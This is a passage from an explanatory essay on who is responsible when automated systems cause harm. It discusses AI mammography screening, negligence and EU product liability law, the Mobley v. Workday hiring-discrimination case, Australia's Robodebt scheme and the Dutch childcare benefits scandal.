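- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts.
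- **Tracing.** Its behaviour can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do, and who understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

In the case of the woman whose cancer the software missed, tracking applies to the whole screening programme as well as the software. If she told the radiographer that she had felt a lump, that would be a strong reason for further tests. The software analyses only the image, but the programme would still respond to that reason if the radiographer could send her directly to a doctor. The programme would fail the tracking test if it processed her scan as usual and reported it as "normal". It would also fail if managers raised the threshold whenever the budget was tight, without considering the extra cancers they would miss.

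Tracing requires someone who knew how often the software misses cancers and on which scanners, and who accepted responsibility for using it. A medical director who had studied the figures and signed the decision would qualify. One who bought the software because it had a certificate probably would not, unless they could easily have obtained the figures. A radiologist who approves scans in a few seconds without knowing the software's weaknesses would not qualify either, so having a person review every scan is neither necessary nor enough.

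The tests are more useful for designing a programme than for settling a dispute, because people can disagree about which reasons are relevant. The programme is meant to screen as many women as possible within its budget, but this woman wanted a person to look at her scan, so even software that follows the programme's reasons perfectly will sometimes go against hers.

### Negligence and the missing counterfactual

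To win compensation for negligence, a patient usually has to show that the hospital or screening programme fell below a reasonable standard of care and that this caused her harm. A programme would probably be negligent if it used the software on a scanner that the software's maker had excluded, or ignored warnings from its monitoring system. It might also struggle to defend a threshold as out of date as the one in the London test of Google's software. The patient would have to challenge a decision that covered thousands of scans and was made long before her own scan, and most of the relevant documents would belong to the programme or the maker.

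Proving causation may be harder still. By the earlier estimates, as many as 77 of the 70,000 women with unread scans would learn of a cancer before the next screening, but radiologists would have found only 16 of those cancers. If all 77 women sued, each would have a 21% chance, statistically, of being one of the 16. Many courts require a claimant to show that the fault more probably than not caused the harm, so all 77 would lose there if they had only the statistics as evidence.

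Experts can improve on the statistics by examining each scan. A clear mass in an unread image would be strong evidence, even allowing for hindsight. The woman must still show that an earlier diagnosis would have changed her treatment or her chance of survival. A programme could make these disputes easier to settle by keeping every cleared scan with its score and agreeing in advance to have radiologists read any disputed scan, mixed in with ordinary ones, without knowing the outcome.

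### The new product liability directive

A patient can also claim against the maker under product liability law. She has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm, but not that the maker was careless. Lawyers long disputed whether the EU's 1985 directive covered software. Its replacement, Directive 2024/2853, expressly covers it, including AI systems and software that runs on the maker's servers. The new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

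A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. One missed cancer wouldn't prove a defect, since people aren't entitled to expect a classifier to find every tumour. A patient would have a better case if the software missed far more cancers than its maker had stated, or failed on a type of scanner it was supposed to support. Because the software tends to repeat its errors across patients, evidence from other patients could help her more than it would in a claim against a single radiologist.

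To address the imbalance of information between patient and maker, the directive also lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the patient has presented a plausible claim. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the maker can rebut this. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that they are likely.

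Makers have a defence similar to Matthias's argument: they can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. But according to the directive's preamble, a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. Makers also remain liable for defects caused by their own updates, or by their failure to supply updates needed for safety. So a maker may have to pay even if nobody deserves blame.

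The European Commission proposed a companion directive in 2022 to help people prove fault in claims involving AI, including claims against organisations that use it. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. A patient who believes that the software was sound but the hospital used it badly must therefore rely on national negligence law, including for any help in obtaining evidence.

### What makers of autonomous medical AI have accepted

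Digital Diagnostics, as the maker of the diabetic eye test IDx-DR is now called, carries medical malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the system's diagnoses, which is more than the law required. The test works without a clinician, and a family doctor who can't interpret a retinal image would have little reason to use it if the maker didn't accept liability. The company's founder, Michael Abràmoff, has argued that makers of autonomous AI should accept liability whenever customers use the product properly and for its approved purpose. The American Medical Association adopted a similar policy in 2019, stating that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage the risk of misdiagnosis and must accept liability for it.

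The promise leaves the clinic responsible for some errors. If staff use the system on a patient outside the approved group or fail to pass on a referral, the maker can argue that the staff were at fault. The promise may also affect the threshold for flagging a patient. A maker that pays for missed disease but not for needless referrals has a financial reason to flag more patients, while specialists and patients bear the burden of the false alarms.

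In Europe, makers of medical devices must have enough financial cover for their potential liability, in proportion to the risk and the size of the company. This rule applies to Vara, whose software may now clear some mammograms alone. It ensures that some money is available, but a screening programme would still need a contract that sets out who handles a claim and who pays when the company and the programme both contributed to the error.

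### Mobley v. Workday

The new directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would rarely help a rejected job applicant. In the United States, applicants are trying to hold a software maker liable under discrimination law.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment platform and was turned down every time. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. Workday replied that it only sells software and that the discrimination statutes don't apply to it.

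Those statutes cover employers, which they define to include "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the case to continue on that basis. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she reasoned that a company could be an agent if employers had handed it a traditional part of their job, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program then did the work. But software that merely applied an employer's own criteria "in a rote way" would not be taking part in the decision.

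Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know this. A claim of intentional discrimination against the employers would fail because they did not intend to discriminate. If the law didn't reach the vendor either, nobody would be liable. The vendor in this example knows exactly what the tool does, so the legal gap doesn't come from the machine being unpredictable.

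Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley's remaining federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The federal government has since turned against such claims, withdrawing its guidance on AI in hiring in January 2025 and ordering agencies that April to give disparate impact a low priority. Chang argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the case against Workday can survive this because it relies on the wording of the statutes and the ordinary law of agency, neither of which a federal agency can withdraw.

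Under the ordinary law of agency, an agent normally acts under someone else's control, which is hard to show here because employers can't inspect Workday's scoring rules. Chang replies that a right to control is enough, even if the employer seldom uses it. Employers can switch features off, override a result or end the contract. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its customers keep "full control and human oversight" of hiring. That statement supports Workday's claim that it makes no decisions, but it also helps Chang show that Workday acts under its customers' control.

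Workday raised a separate objection to the age claim in January 2026, arguing that the federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not applicants, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, according to HR Dive. Lin disagreed, and in March Workday asked for permission to appeal the point before trial.

In May 2025, Lin had let the age claim go forward provisionally as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants over 40 could join. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports two further rulings against the company in June 2026. Workday must face claims under California law even from people outside the state, because it allegedly acted from its California headquarters. It must also face a claim that its software screens out disabled people by using indirect signs of disability,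 such as gaps in employment. In September, the applicants asked Lin to certify the race, sex, age and disability claims as class actions.

Workday opposed that request on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of them. The disputed features are optional. Workday says that, of the employers in the applicants' statements, 112 had turned one on and nearly 500 had not, and that applicants described the same rejection or silence from both groups.

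The objection about who was scored is serious, because software that never ran can't have discriminated. The comparison of outcomes is much weaker, because most applications fail wherever people send them. Similar stories are therefore little evidence of whether older applicants failed more often when the AI was on. Workday also says that the data exchanged in the case contains no ages and that the applicants' expert did not analyse age. That may defeat the claim, but it would not show that the software was fair.

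Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday was the employers' agent or whether its software discriminated. If Lin refuses to let the applicants proceed as a group, most would have to sue alone over software whose workings they can't see, and few would find that worth the cost.

Making the vendor liable wouldn't release the employers, since the law already prevents them from escaping liability by delegating the work. Connecticut made this explicit in a law, in force since October 2026, that bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

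### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The scheme did not use machine learning, and its mistakes were predictable from basic arithmetic. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual totals. When welfare and tax records seemed to disagree and the person did not supply payslips, the software divided the annual income equally among the fortnights and calculated a debt.

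A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. The annual income is A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would count A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, although the person earned nothing in that time. If every dollar earned reduced the benefit by 50 cents, the software would calculate a debt of A$6,500 that the person did not owe.

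Officials used averaging before Robodebt, but they also examined discrepancies and could ask employers for payroll records. Robodebt removed most of that work and left people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The earlier reviewers had both checked the machine's answer and gathered the facts needed to reach a correct one.

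In 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge the rulings in a higher part of the tribunal, where decisions were normally public, and kept using the method for everyone else. In November 2019, it conceded in a court case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

The Federal Court later found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. The government refunded the money and cancelled the remaining debts. In a 2020 settlement, it also agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation, an average of less than A$300 a person. In September 2025, after evidence emerged of what officials had known, it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

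That evidence came from a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, which reported in July 2023. Holmes called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from families who linked relatives' suicides to the debts. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law, and that the proposal put to Cabinet the next year did not reveal the problem. It also found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled, which he denied.

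Holmes referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter. Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from “robodebt”* identifies them as Morrison and five officials. The NACC at first declined to investigate and began only in April 2025. Its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (March 2026) found that Mark Withnell engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading officials from another department while they prepared the Cabinet proposal. It made a similar finding about another senior official, Serena Wilson, and cleared the other four people.

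Neither finding has led to a conviction. Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* reports that the NACC found too little admissible evidence to prove an offence, partly because criminal courts could not use key admissions made to its investigators. Compelling people to speak had helped to explain the scheme but made it harder to punish anyone for it. A public service inquiry in 2024 found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. The penalties for those still employed included reprimands, fines and demotion.

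Morrison (2026) treats the outcome as vindication in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*. The NACC accepted that officials had given him misleading advice. A minister can reasonably rely on a department for technical matters, but if every minister may rely on advice and every official on colleagues, a scheme can harm hundreds of thousands of people and leave very few to blame. Matthias's gap can therefore appear without a learning machine, because an organisation can divide knowledge and authority among so many people that nobody has enough of both to be held responsible.

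### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a classifier from 2013 to score applications by their risk of error or fraud. The classifier learned from past claims, and officials themselves examined the applications with the highest scores. Not having Dutch nationality was one factor that raised the score, and the Dutch data protection authority later found that using it was unlawful discrimination.

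According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials weren't told why an application had scored highly. They also applied the law so strictly that a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could make a family repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. Finding such a mistake would seem to confirm the high score, though similar checks of low-scoring families might have found just as many mistakes. The classifier caused only part of the harm, because many families came under suspicion in other ways, such as investigations of entire childcare agencies.

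The Dutch childcare benefits scandal affected tens of thousands of parents. The government resigned over it in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and stayed in office. Parents recognised as victims received at least €30,000 each. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for the discriminatory processing, a fine paid from public money to another part of the state.
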